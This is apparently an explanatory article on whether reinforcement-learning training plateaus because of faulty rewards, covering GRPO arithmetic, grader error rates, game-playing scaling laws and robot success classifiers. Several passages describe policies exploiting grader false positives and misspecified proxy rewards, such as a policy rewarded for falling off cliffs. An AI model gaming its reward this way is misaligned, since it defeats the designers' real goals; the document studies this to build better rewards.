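# Reward-limited ceilings in reinforcement learning, and whether language-model post-training saturates

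## What is a reward-limited ceiling, and what else can stop training from improving?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a score called a reward, and shifts towards actions that earn higher rewards. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, large language models. During training, the score often climbs for a while and then flattens, although the system still gets many tasks wrong. One possible cause is the reward itself. If some wrong behaviour earns as much reward as right behaviour, a system can collect nearly all the reward available while failing at the task, and more training will not help.

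Suppose a language model answers maths problems and a short program marks the answers. The model is the *policy*, the general term for the system being trained. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a problem, from the first word of working to the final answer. The marking program is the *grader* (papers often say "verifier"). It extracts the final answer, compares it with an answer key, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. These marks are the *proxy reward*, the score that training maximises. The designer wants to improve *true performance*, which is how well the model does the task, as an error-free judge would score it.

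The two can differ for mundane reasons. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, points out that a program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", even though they are the same number. It cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The designer also first has to decide what "true" means. If the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is an error, and a program that reads only the last line cannot catch it.

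To study the gap, experimenters need an *oracle*, a grader that they treat as error-free and use to measure true performance. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, chose sums of decimal numbers because exact arithmetic can serve as the oracle. They trained on a copy of this grader with errors deliberately added, and plotted the scores from both graders. On harder tasks, the oracle is an approximation, such as a stronger model or a fuller set of tests.

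### RLVR and one step of GRPO

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, trains a language model on automatic pass/fail marks. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the term. Until then, developers usually scored outputs with a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct response and zero otherwise. Training used about 30,000 prompts, made up of maths problems with answer keys and instructions with constraints that a program can check. It also kept a *KL penalty*, a term that penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting model.

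A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced as a less computationally demanding version of an older method. The older method trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt from the policy and uses their average reward as the estimate.

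Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at one problem and the grader marks three of them correct. The mean mark is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. The *advantage* of a rollout is its mark minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- each of the three accepted rollouts gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- each of the five rejected rollouts gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

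The update then makes the accepted rollouts more probable and the rejected ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a lucky guess at the end reinforces all the steps before it.

If the grader mistakenly accepts a fourth answer that is wrong, the mean and standard deviation both become 0.5. The three right answers drop from +1.29 to +1, and the wrong one rises from −0.77 to +1, so the update treats all four the same.

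Dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger on prompts where nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts succeed, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If the grader accepts only one rollout in eight, that rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65, twice the push in the example above. The larger push is useful if the rollout really succeeded, but it reinforces an error if the grader wrongly accepted an answer to a hard problem.

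If the grader gives all eight rollouts the same mark, whether 1 or 0, every mark equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the *gradient*, the direction in which the update moves the network's weights. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G independent rollouts has identical marks with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, this probability is about 2% when p = 3/8 and 66% when p = 0.05.

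In practice, the waste can be large. Nie and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with groups of four answers. In one logged run, every answer got the same mark in 69% of the groups, and most of these groups had only wrong answers. After 200 steps, test accuracy averaged 28.4% over seven runs, against 25.5% for the untrained model. With groups of eight, on the same problems and for the same number of steps, accuracy reached 81.7%. The reward was therefore not to blame for the flat result in the small-group runs.

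### How a grader goes wrong

A pass/fail grader's *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of correct outputs it rejects. The percentages in the table are measurements Gupta and Joshi report for a language model grading answers on MATH-500, a set of maths problems.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 1 − FNR (83.8%) | FNR (16.2%) |
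| Output is wrong | FPR (33.6%) | 1 − FPR (66.4%) |

A rule-based checker on the same set rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. This contrast fits a pattern described in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai et al., 2025), where language-model judges tend to give wrong solutions too much credit and rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones. But Gupta and Joshi found exceptions in both directions, and they think the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a language model or rule-based.

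Youden's index, J = 1 − FPR − FNR, combines the two rates into a single number. A correct answer earns an average mark of 1 − FNR and a wrong answer earns an average of FPR, so J is the difference between the two averages. J is about 0.50 for the language-model judge in the table and about 0.90 for the rule-based checker. A perfect grader has J = 1. At J = 0 the marks carry no information, as with a grader that passes 70% of right and wrong answers alike. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of noisy training around J and describes a grader with negative J as anti-informative, because it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

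J does not capture whether errors are random or systematic. A *random* error is independent of the prompt and of everything in the output except its correctness. A *systematic* error depends on some property of the prompt or output, so it repeats. For example, a grader might reject "1/2" whenever the key has "0.5". In the audit of maths graders, one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

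An *exploitable false positive* is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. For example, a judge might pass any answer that contains a certain word. Egashira and colleagues note that FPR and FNR stay constant under random error but can change under systematic error, because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid the mistakes. Error rates measured before training can therefore be misleading. Random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable ones can stop or reverse it, though both claims need qualification.

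### Plateaus, ceilings and the test for a reward limit

A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which the measured score stops rising. The term doesn't imply any particular cause, and the score may start rising again later.

A *ceiling* is the level of performance that a given training setup would approach with unlimited compute. Nobody can train with unlimited compute, so a ceiling is always inferred, usually from a curve fitted to the training that was done. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) defines the ceiling for a fixed model and fixed training data. Even then, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision was enough to raise the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so it makes little sense to speak of a single ceiling for a model or a task.

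A *reward-limited ceiling* is a ceiling on true performance that a better reward would raise with all else fixed. One can test for it by repeating the training with a more accurate grader, keeping the starting model, problems, algorithm and compute the same, and scoring both runs with an oracle. If true performance settles at a higher level with the better grader, the reward was the limit. Egashira and colleagues use "plateau" in a narrower sense than the one used here, applying it only where the oracle score converges below the level that the same training reaches with a clean grader.

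Gupta and Joshi list several runs that come close to the test. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye got a best reward of 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter grader and 0.871 with a thirty-billion-parameter one. After Xu and colleagues repaired the false rejections of a rule-based checker, the final score rose from 51.82 to 54.46.

Gaps like these are suggestive, but when a run with a better grader scores higher after the same number of steps, the grader may have raised the final level or only brought the policy to the same level sooner. Telling these apart requires runs long enough for both curves to flatten, or a curve fit reliable enough to predict where they will. If each run is scored by its own training grader, the comparison also partly reflects differences between the graders.

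A negative result also doesn't rule out a reward limit in larger models. A better grader may change nothing because the model is too small to benefit from it, but it could still improve a larger model.

### The rival causes

A flat curve has at least six other explanations:

- The policy never samples correct behaviour. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, a policy that starts with zero probability of a right answer stays at zero, however good the grader.
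- The tasks are exhausted. Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, saw the number of prompts with every rollout correct keep rising during training, which left fewer and fewer prompts that could teach anything.
- The network is too small, or it has lost the ability to learn. Khatri and colleagues found a higher ceiling for a larger model, and some networks also become worse at learning new things the longer they train.
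- The training recipe is poor. Yu and colleagues got 30% on the 2024 AIME, a competition-maths exam, with plain GRPO, and 50% from the same base model after a series of changes to the procedure.
- The score has a maximum. The 70-billion-parameter model of Lambert and colleagues scored 93.5% on GSM8K both before and after RLVR, and they put this down to a test that was already close to saturation.
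- The grader misreports the score. True performance may still be rising while grading errors hide it; according to Gupta and Joshi, the method of extracting the final answer can by itself shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

These causes can be hard to tell apart in a real run. For instance, "never samples" usually means "never samples within this budget", because a language model rarely gives exactly zero probability to anything. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight will contain a success only about once in 1,250 groups, which is effectively never. Early in the training that Nie and colleagues studied, 57.5% of the prompts showed no successes and another 22.5% showed only successes. The same model reached 81.7% on the test set with larger groups, which suggests that many of the problems with no successes were within its reach.

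Filtering out the useless groups is a partial remedy. Yu and colleagues keep drawing prompts until the batch contains only groups with mixed marks, which accounts for the last 8 of their 20 points. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that when every prompt gets the same number of attempts, this filter mostly discards the hardest and easiest problems, so training drifts towards problems of medium difficulty. It proposes spending more attempts on the hard problems instead.

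The recipe and the reward are also hard to separate. Plain GRPO, as Yu and colleagues first ran it, penalised any response that ran past the length limit, which is in effect a false negative when the reasoning is sound. Leaving the cut-off responses out of the update raised the score from 30% to 36%, and later adding a penalty that grows gradually with length raised it from 38% to 41%. So roughly 9 of the 20 points that look like gains from a better recipe came from changing how training treats over-long answers, though the split depends on the order in which they added the changes. Anyone running an experiment that holds "all else" fixed has to decide in advance whether such a rule counts as recipe or reward.

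Exhausted tasks and a fooled grader are especially hard to tell apart. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the grader accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy produced, almost all rollouts earned full marks, and learning stalled. The run's log would show groups of identical perfect marks and almost no gradient, just as it would if the policy had mastered the sums, and the oracle was needed to show that it had not.

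## What do games show when the reward is exact, and when it is a substitute?

A board game needs no separate oracle because its rules determine who won, so the reward used to train the policy has no grading errors. If performance plateaus under this reward, grading errors cannot be the cause, and the training curve shows the effect of other limits alone. Video games keep a running score, which researchers can hide from the policy while training it on a substitute reward, then use to measure how well it really plays. Researchers ran most of these experiments between 2017 and 2024 with networks that are tiny by current standards, but the results remain useful because the researchers had so much control over the reward.

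### Board games up to perfect play

AlphaZero is a DeepMind algorithm that learns board games by playing against itself. A neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search looks ahead from the current position to improve on the proposals. Training pushes the network's proposals towards the moves the search selected, and its estimates towards the results of the games, which are the only reward.

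Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex gets harder as the board grows, so Jones could vary task difficulty as well as network size. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons.

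Strength in a two-player game depends on the opponent, so Jones used Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the expected score of player 1 is 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400)). A player with a 150-point lead wins about 70% of the games. Only differences between ratings matter, so when a pool of players stops improving, you can't tell from their ratings whether they have reached perfect play or are all stuck far below it. To solve this, Jones used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set its rating to zero. The best networks played as well as MoHex.

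Jones then took the highest rating any network reached at each level of training compute. On every board, this frontier starts flat at random play, climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at a rating of zero. The slope is about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a player with twice the compute of its opponent wins roughly two games in three. A larger board shifts the line without changing its slope. At a fixed amount of compute, each step up in board size lowers the rating by about 430 points, and recovering those points takes about seven times as much compute. Frontiers fitted on the small boards predicted the frontiers on the larger ones well.

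Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the analysis on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and must rotate a quarter of the board after placing each one. They converted Elo ratings into playing strength, γ. The expected score of player 1 against player 2 is γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂), and the Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ. If the rating rises linearly with log₁₀ X, where X is some resource, then γ grows as X^α, where α is the slope divided by 400.

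They trained every network for 10,000 steps, close to the point where more training stopped helping, and repeated each run with six random seeds. Playing strength grew as the 0.88 power of the number of parameters in Connect Four and the 0.87 power in Pentago. When they chose the best network size for each compute budget, strength grew as the 0.55 power of compute in both games. By these figures, a network with twice the parameters should score about 65% against the smaller one, and a network with twice the compute should score about 59% against one with half as much.

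The striking match between the two games doesn't extend to Hex. Neumann and Gros calculate a compute exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's results and say the reason for the difference is unclear. It could be the game, or it could be the architecture, since Jones varied the depth of the networks as well as their width. Such an exponent describes a game together with a training recipe, and I would not expect it to carry over to anything else.

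The size experiment also isolates network size as a cause of plateaus, separate from the reward. Every network had ample training and the same reward, which was exact, but the small networks settled at lower ratings than the large ones. Someone who had trained only one small network would have seen it plateau well short of perfect play, and might have blamed the reward.

At the top, the straight line breaks for a different reason. In Connect Four, the networks beyond the break were within 10 Elo points of a program that solves the game, so they had almost nothing left to learn. The evidence for Pentago is a little weaker because the benchmark was only near-perfect. Neumann and Gros built it by giving their best network ten times as much search and using a four-terabyte database of solved positions to make its moves optimal up to the 18th.

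The published training curves of AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero have long tails with very little improvement. Neumann and Gros take this as a possible sign that the networks were too small for the compute spent on them, by up to a factor of 100 if the trend from Connect Four and Pentago applies. That trend may well not apply, since Go and chess are much larger games and DeepMind used a different type of network.

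Even with exact labels, the choice of measure can hide progress. Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four networks on positions from random games, which a perfect solver had labelled as won, drawn or lost. As the networks grew, their error in predicting these labels barely changed, falling and then rising again, while their playing strength climbed steadily.

### Intrinsic performance

Single-player video games have no direct counterpart to Elo, and performance is usually measured by average points per episode. Equal gains in points may not reflect equal gains in skill. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the policy earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) point out in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that reaching an average of 5 or 10 points takes some ability to aim and dodge, but getting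 from there to 15 or 20 takes little more ability. The scoring rules therefore cause bends in the learning curve.

Their solution is to measure performance in units of compute. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train networks of many sizes in the same way, and record each one's average score against the compute used so far.
2. For each score, find the smallest amount of compute with which a network of any size reached it.
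3. Assign that amount to every policy with that score, as its *intrinsic performance*.

Suppose training a policy to average 15 points takes at least 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. Every policy that averages 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, even if its own training took ten times as many. Intrinsic performance ranks policies in the same order as their average points, but it spaces them further apart where each extra point takes more operations.

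On this scale the learning curves became regular. Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance I approximately follows

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are positive constants. Each term on the right is a bottleneck. With unlimited interactions, the second term vanishes and only the size of the network holds performance back. The formula therefore gives every network size its own ceiling, with no error in the reward. With the constants for the easy mode of StarPilot, a network with ten times the parameters has a ceiling about 34 times higher in intrinsic performance.

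The experiments covered three games from Procgen, a benchmark of procedurally generated video games; a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2; and a toy task in which the policy labels handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The best network size grows as a power of the compute budget, and the last column of the table gives the exponent.

| Environment | α_N | α_E | Best size against compute |
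|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, easy / hard | 0.54 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.43 |
| StarPilot, easy / hard | 0.32 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| FruitBot, easy / hard | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Dota 2 (fitted to a skill rating) | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| MNIST, shortest horizon | 0.26 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

Hilton and colleagues advise against relying on the exact values, because they took snapshots from single runs instead of tuning a separate run for each compute budget, and because the fitted exponents depend on which part of training is included in the fit. They are more confident that the power law holds once the earliest part of training is excluded.

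In CoinRun, the average score can flatten near its maximum while the policy keeps improving at a predictable rate. Each episode gives 10 points if the policy collects a coin and nothing otherwise, so the average cannot exceed 10. Hilton and colleagues found that the ratio of failures to successes falls as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of about −0.40 in easy mode. Every tenfold increase in intrinsic performance cuts the ratio to about 40% of its previous value. Starting from a success rate of 90%, three such increases give 95.8%, 98.3% and 99.3%. The gains shrink from nearly 6 percentage points to 1, so the curve seems to level off on an ordinary plot even though the ratio improves by the same factor each time.

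However, rescaling only translates scores that some network has reached, so it can't predict scores that none has reached. It also depends on the family of networks and the recipe used to establish the frontier, and a different recipe could produce a different frontier. Even when rescaling shows that a plateau comes from the scoring, there could still be a ceiling at higher scores.

Dota 2 policies play each other, so Hilton and colleagues measured their performance with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. A simple power law fitted well except at the highest ratings, and they conjectured that their family of networks had a maximum attainable rating. They tried two formulas that include such a maximum. One gave a maximum of 35 and the other 54, and they had too little data near the top to choose between them. Even though the reward was not in dispute, the estimated ceiling depended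 mostly on the formula.

### When larger networks get worse on an exact reward

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) describes two games in which, unlike in the examples so far, larger networks can do worse than smaller ones. In Checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds from pits, AlphaZero's rating rises with network size up to a point and then falls. The rules still determine the result of every game without error, so correcting the reward could not fix this decline. The networks also had more to learn, since a set of networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings in Oware.

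The proposed explanation starts from how often board positions occur. In Connect Four and Pentago, positions follow Zipf's law, in which the nth most common position appears with a frequency proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0 in these games. The most common positions are openings, because every game passes through them before branching out. AlphaZero networks fit common positions best, and larger networks fit rarer positions better than smaller networks do.

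The game trees of Oware and Checkers have a different shape. Players remove pieces during the game, so the tree widens and then narrows, and many games end in the same few nearly empty boards. These endings are among the most frequent positions in the training data. In Oware, their share of positions rises from almost none to more than 80% at a certain frequency rank, where the prediction error of all but the largest networks jumps by up to a factor of ten.

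The largest networks avoid the jump, but they predict early positions worse than small networks do, and late positions better. The loss on early positions matters more, because a tree search can usually work out a nearly finished game without help but relies on the network's judgement in the opening. During training, the largest Oware network's error on early positions fell and then rose, as if it had learned the openings and then forgotten them.

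Neumann and Gros suspect that shifting targets cause the forgetting. Even when the reward is exact, the label for an opening position changes as the players improve, because it depends on how they play the rest of the game. The label for a late position changes little, because the outcome of a nearly finished game hardly depends on who is playing.

This account is plausible but not established. The pattern is much harder to see in Checkers, and removing late positions from the Oware training data did not solve the problem. When Neumann and Gros first saw the failure in Oware in 2022, they suspected a different cause, the input format, which uses whole numbers instead of the zeros and ones used for Connect Four and Pentago. In a toy problem with a similar failure, the large networks trained normally once a new network had to beat the old one before replacing it. For the question of reward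 limits, the cause matters less than the fact that larger networks performed worse even though the reward was perfect.

### Hiding the score from Atari players

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a proxy reward misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. In most applications this is hard to check, because nobody can observe the true reward. It can be checked in Atari games, because the game's score is still available after researchers remove it from training.

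*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this to test a reward learned from people. A contractor watches two clips of the policy's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to assign rewards that predict these choices. If its rewards add up to R₁ over clip 1 and R₂ over clip 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)). This has the same form as the expected score in Neumann and Gros's work, with clips in place of players. The policy trains on the predicted rewards while new comparisons keep arriving, which helps stop the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

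The useful part of the design is that Christiano and colleagues trained policies in three ways:

- on the true reward
- on a reward model that learned from artificial comparisons, in which the clip with the higher true reward always wins
- on a reward model that learned from human comparisons

All three are evaluated on the true reward, so the gaps between them are fairly easy to interpret. The artificial comparisons contain no human mistakes, so if a policy trained on them falls short of one trained on the true reward, the loss comes from having to reconstruct a reward from a limited number of comparisons. Any further loss with human comparisons comes from people disagreeing with the score. The experiments on eight simulated robotics tasks also varied the number of artificial comparisons from 350 to 1,400, compared with 700 from people, which separates the effect of the amount of feedback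 from that of its quality.

Agents learned most of the original tasks from between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback. On some tasks, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people may give a better-shaped reward, one that credits progress before any points are scored. A reward can therefore measure success exactly and still be hard to learn from. Even when the reward is a win signal, which has no errors, a more informative reward might raise the level that training reaches or speed up training.

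*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) extended the method by having the policy imitate human play before training on preferences. This did better than imitation alone in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in two, without training on the game score. It also made progress possible in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a policy must explore for a long time before it earns anything. But demonstrations change where the policy starts and what it tries, as well as the data used to learn the reward, so an improvement over preferences alone doesn't show that the reward was more accurate.

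### More capable agents on a faulty reward

If a reward is slightly wrong, a weak policy may never find the behaviour that exploits the error. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested what happens as policies become more capable. It defined nine faulty rewards across four environments, trained policies on them, and scored the results with the true reward. The faults were of three types:

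- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. In a traffic simulation, for example, the true reward might combine commute time with acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, and the proxy might put too little weight on one of them.
- Ontological errors: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
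- Scope errors: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, such as one stretch of road.

The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. Four of these drops were phase transitions, sudden changes in behaviour as the network grew. Sudden drops make extrapolation unreliable, because small policies can look fine up to the size at which the fault starts to matter. In the other four cases, the true reward did not drop, so showing that a reward is faulty isn't enough to show that it limits performance.

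Larger networks also did worse in Oware, where the reward had no flaws, so a drop in performance with size does not prove that the reward is bad. The missing control is a set of policies of the same sizes trained on the true reward.

More recent theory shows that a small fault in the reward can do serious damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example with a terminal goal, which is what the designer wants, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards it. Reaching the terminal goal gives a large reward M but sends the policy back to an ordinary state for a very long time. The faulty proxy also gives a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, and a policy that stays there averages M/20 per step. If the round trip to the terminal goal takes 1,000 steps, repeating it averages only about M/1,000 per step. The policy that maximises the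 average proxy reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal and never goes on to the terminal one.

This is a pure case of a reward-limited ceiling, since further optimisation only makes the policy more certain to stay. The example is constructed, however, and depends on a reward that the policy can collect repeatedly and a long delay after the real goal. It does not show how often practical rewards have both features.

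### Changing the quality of a helper reward in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and collects keys, and points are so rare that random play almost never earns any. One remedy is to add an auxiliary reward for intermediate steps. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 97 written instructions for the game, such as climbing down a particular ladder, and a vision-language model to judge whether the policy was following them. The model turns the recent screen images into one list of numbers and the instruction into another, and the reward depends on how similar the two lists are.

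On its own, this reward made performance worse. The table compares it with PPO, a standard training algorithm that here receives only the game's own reward, and with an exploration bonus that rewards unfamiliar observations. Minigrid is a game of finding objects in a set order, and Crafter is a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The scores combine success rates on the individual steps and are comparable only within a column.

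| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Language reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Language reward, repaired | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Language reward + bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Repaired language reward + bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Huang and colleagues traced the problem to false positives. The similarity measure gave high scores to recordings they had cut short or reversed, and to instructions they had negated. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy collected reward for falling off cliffs. These errors could also build up over an episode. The system capped the reward for each instruction and went on to the next once the policy reached the cap, so enough false rewards could move the system past an instruction the policy had never carried out.

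The repair gives the reward at most once for each instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a high threshold. It also reduces the reward for instructions that seem to succeed suspiciously often. In Montezuma's Revenge, adding the original language reward to the exploration bonus barely raised the score (from 0.174 to 0.176), while adding the repaired one raised it to 0.267. The starting network, the game and the bonus were the same, so this is good evidence that the quality of the auxiliary reward was limiting the policy. A second version of the language reward, which uses several frames instead of one, gave a similar score of 0.279, but with much more variation between runs.

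The results in the other two games are less encouraging. In Minigrid, the repaired reward with the bonus scored only slightly higher than the bonus alone. In Crafter, every version of the language reward did worse than no auxiliary reward at all. Huang and colleagues attribute the Crafter result to the fixed list of instructions, which did not account for events such as a zombie attack. If they are right, even a perfect judge of whether the agent followed the instructions would not have helped much, because the instructions were a poor guide to the task.

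Crafter also shows that a judge's test results before training can reveal little about how well it will work as a reward. On held-out examples, 98% of the cases the single-frame judge accepted were correct, and it accepted 98% of the correct cases. Yet the policy scored 9.4 when trained with the judge and 16.8 when trained without it. The instructions probably explain part of the gap, but Huang and colleagues also point out that a policy in training reaches situations unlike any in the test set, and that false positives are far more common in those situations.

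One experiment compared false negatives and false positives directly by replacing the language model with an oracle and adding mistakes on purpose. One version withheld the reward at a certain percentage of the correct places. Another kept all the correct rewards and added a small one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. The false positives lowered the final score more, but the two percentages refer to different things. A map has many more locations than correct places, so 10% of the map could mean far more errors than 10% of the correct places. The experiment supports the view that scattered false rewards are harmful, but it is weaker evidence that one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

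The theory in the same paper has a similar gap. Huang and colleagues treat the auxiliary reward as an estimate of future success. They prove that overestimates can loosen a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best possible one, while underestimates keep the bound intact. A looser bound allows worse performance but doesn't imply it, and they conclude only that false positives may slow convergence. Their scores come from training runs of limited length, so the jump from 0.176 to 0.267 could reflect a higher final level, faster learning, or both.

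## How has reward quality been shown to limit robots?

Robots have no built-in score like the one in an Atari game. To reward a robot for folding a towel, a program has to work out from camera images or sensor readings whether the towel is folded, and it will sometimes be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) lists workarounds researchers had tried, such as motion sensors on door handles, tracking markers on objects, scales under everything the robot handles, and a second robot arm that holds the object so that its position is known. These are hard to use with rope, cloth or food, because every part of a soft object can move separately.

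A simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can supply an exact reward or test an inexact one. *SOLE-R1* (2026) tests a video-language model as a robot's only source of reward, and measures success with signals that neither the policy nor the reward model receives during training. An episode counts as a success if the robot meets the condition at any moment, so lifting an object can be enough even if the robot then drops it. The results average three training runs per task in simulation but come from only one on the real robot. Small samples like this are common in robotics, where every attempt takes real time and someone often has to reset the scene.

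### From labelled images to a reward

The usual substitute for an exact reward is a *success classifier*, a network that estimates from an image whether the task is done. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe the basic recipe:

1. A person collects images and labels each one as a success or a failure.
2. A network learns to predict the label, and outputs a probability of success p for any new image.
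3. During training, the robot's reward in each state is log p.

An image with p = 0.9 gets a reward of about −0.1, and one with p = 0.01 gets about −4.6. Since p often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, the reward can give some credit for partial progress.

Like the language reward in Crafter, the classifier is unreliable in situations unlike its training examples. Unless the failure examples cover nearly everything the robot could do, the policy can learn to exploit the classifier's errors.

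### False positives against false negatives

Lin and colleagues tested false positive and false negative rewards separately. A simulated robot arm had to move its hand to a target, and the true reward was positive whenever the hand was close enough. In one version, they flipped negative rewards to positive with a fixed probability, and in the other they flipped positive rewards to negative. They used the same training algorithm throughout. The arm still learned the task with a very high false negative rate, but its performance fell sharply as the false positive rate increased.

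As in the Montezuma's Revenge experiment, part of this difference arises because success is rare. If the hand is at the target in 5 of every 100 steps, a 20% false negative rate removes one of the five correct rewards, while a 20% false positive rate adds 19 incorrect ones over the other 95 steps.

Lin and colleagues explain that a false positive encourages the policy to return to a state where it hasn't achieved anything. This explanation fits systematic errors better than the random flips in their experiment. With random flips, the target still earns the highest average reward, so the best policy stays the same. The drop is therefore more likely to reflect slow or unstable learning than a lower ceiling, and it is based on only two runs per setting.

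A second result in the same paper looks much more like a ceiling. The standard reward for one reaching task counts any position within 5 cm of the target as a success. Policies trained on it stopped improving at about that distance, because every position within 5 cm earns the same reward. Lin and colleagues also trained policies on a reward that is positive only when the observation matches the goal exactly. This reward has no false positives but a great many false negatives, so the algorithm has to create positive examples by relabeling past attempts as if the place the arm reached had been the goal. These policies kept getting closer to the target. The 5 cm reward therefore limited true performance only if the designer wanted the arm to get closer than 5 cm.

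Some developers accept more false negatives to avoid false positives. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether a robot had succeeded, and its yes-or-no answers too often counted failures as successes. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives in a set of 40 hand-labelled attempts. A stricter threshold can also reject real successes, but if Lin and colleagues are right, those errors do less harm than false positives.

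### Correcting the classifier during training

Singh and colleagues used human labels to find false positives while the policy was training. At fixed intervals, the system showed a person the image that the classifier had rated most likely to show success since the last query, and asked whether the task was done. The answer became training data for the classifier. Asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain, a common strategy in machine learning, worked less well. A policy that exploits the classifier moves toward the states with the highest scores, so the harmful errors will be among those states.

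They combined the queries with an existing method, VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier using states the policy has visited as examples of failure. The table shows success rates on a real robot arm, each from 10 trials. Each task started with 80 images of success, and the methods with queries used between 25 and 75 of them.

| Task and training time | Fixed classifier | Queries | VICE | Both |
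|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster, 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box, 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf, 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

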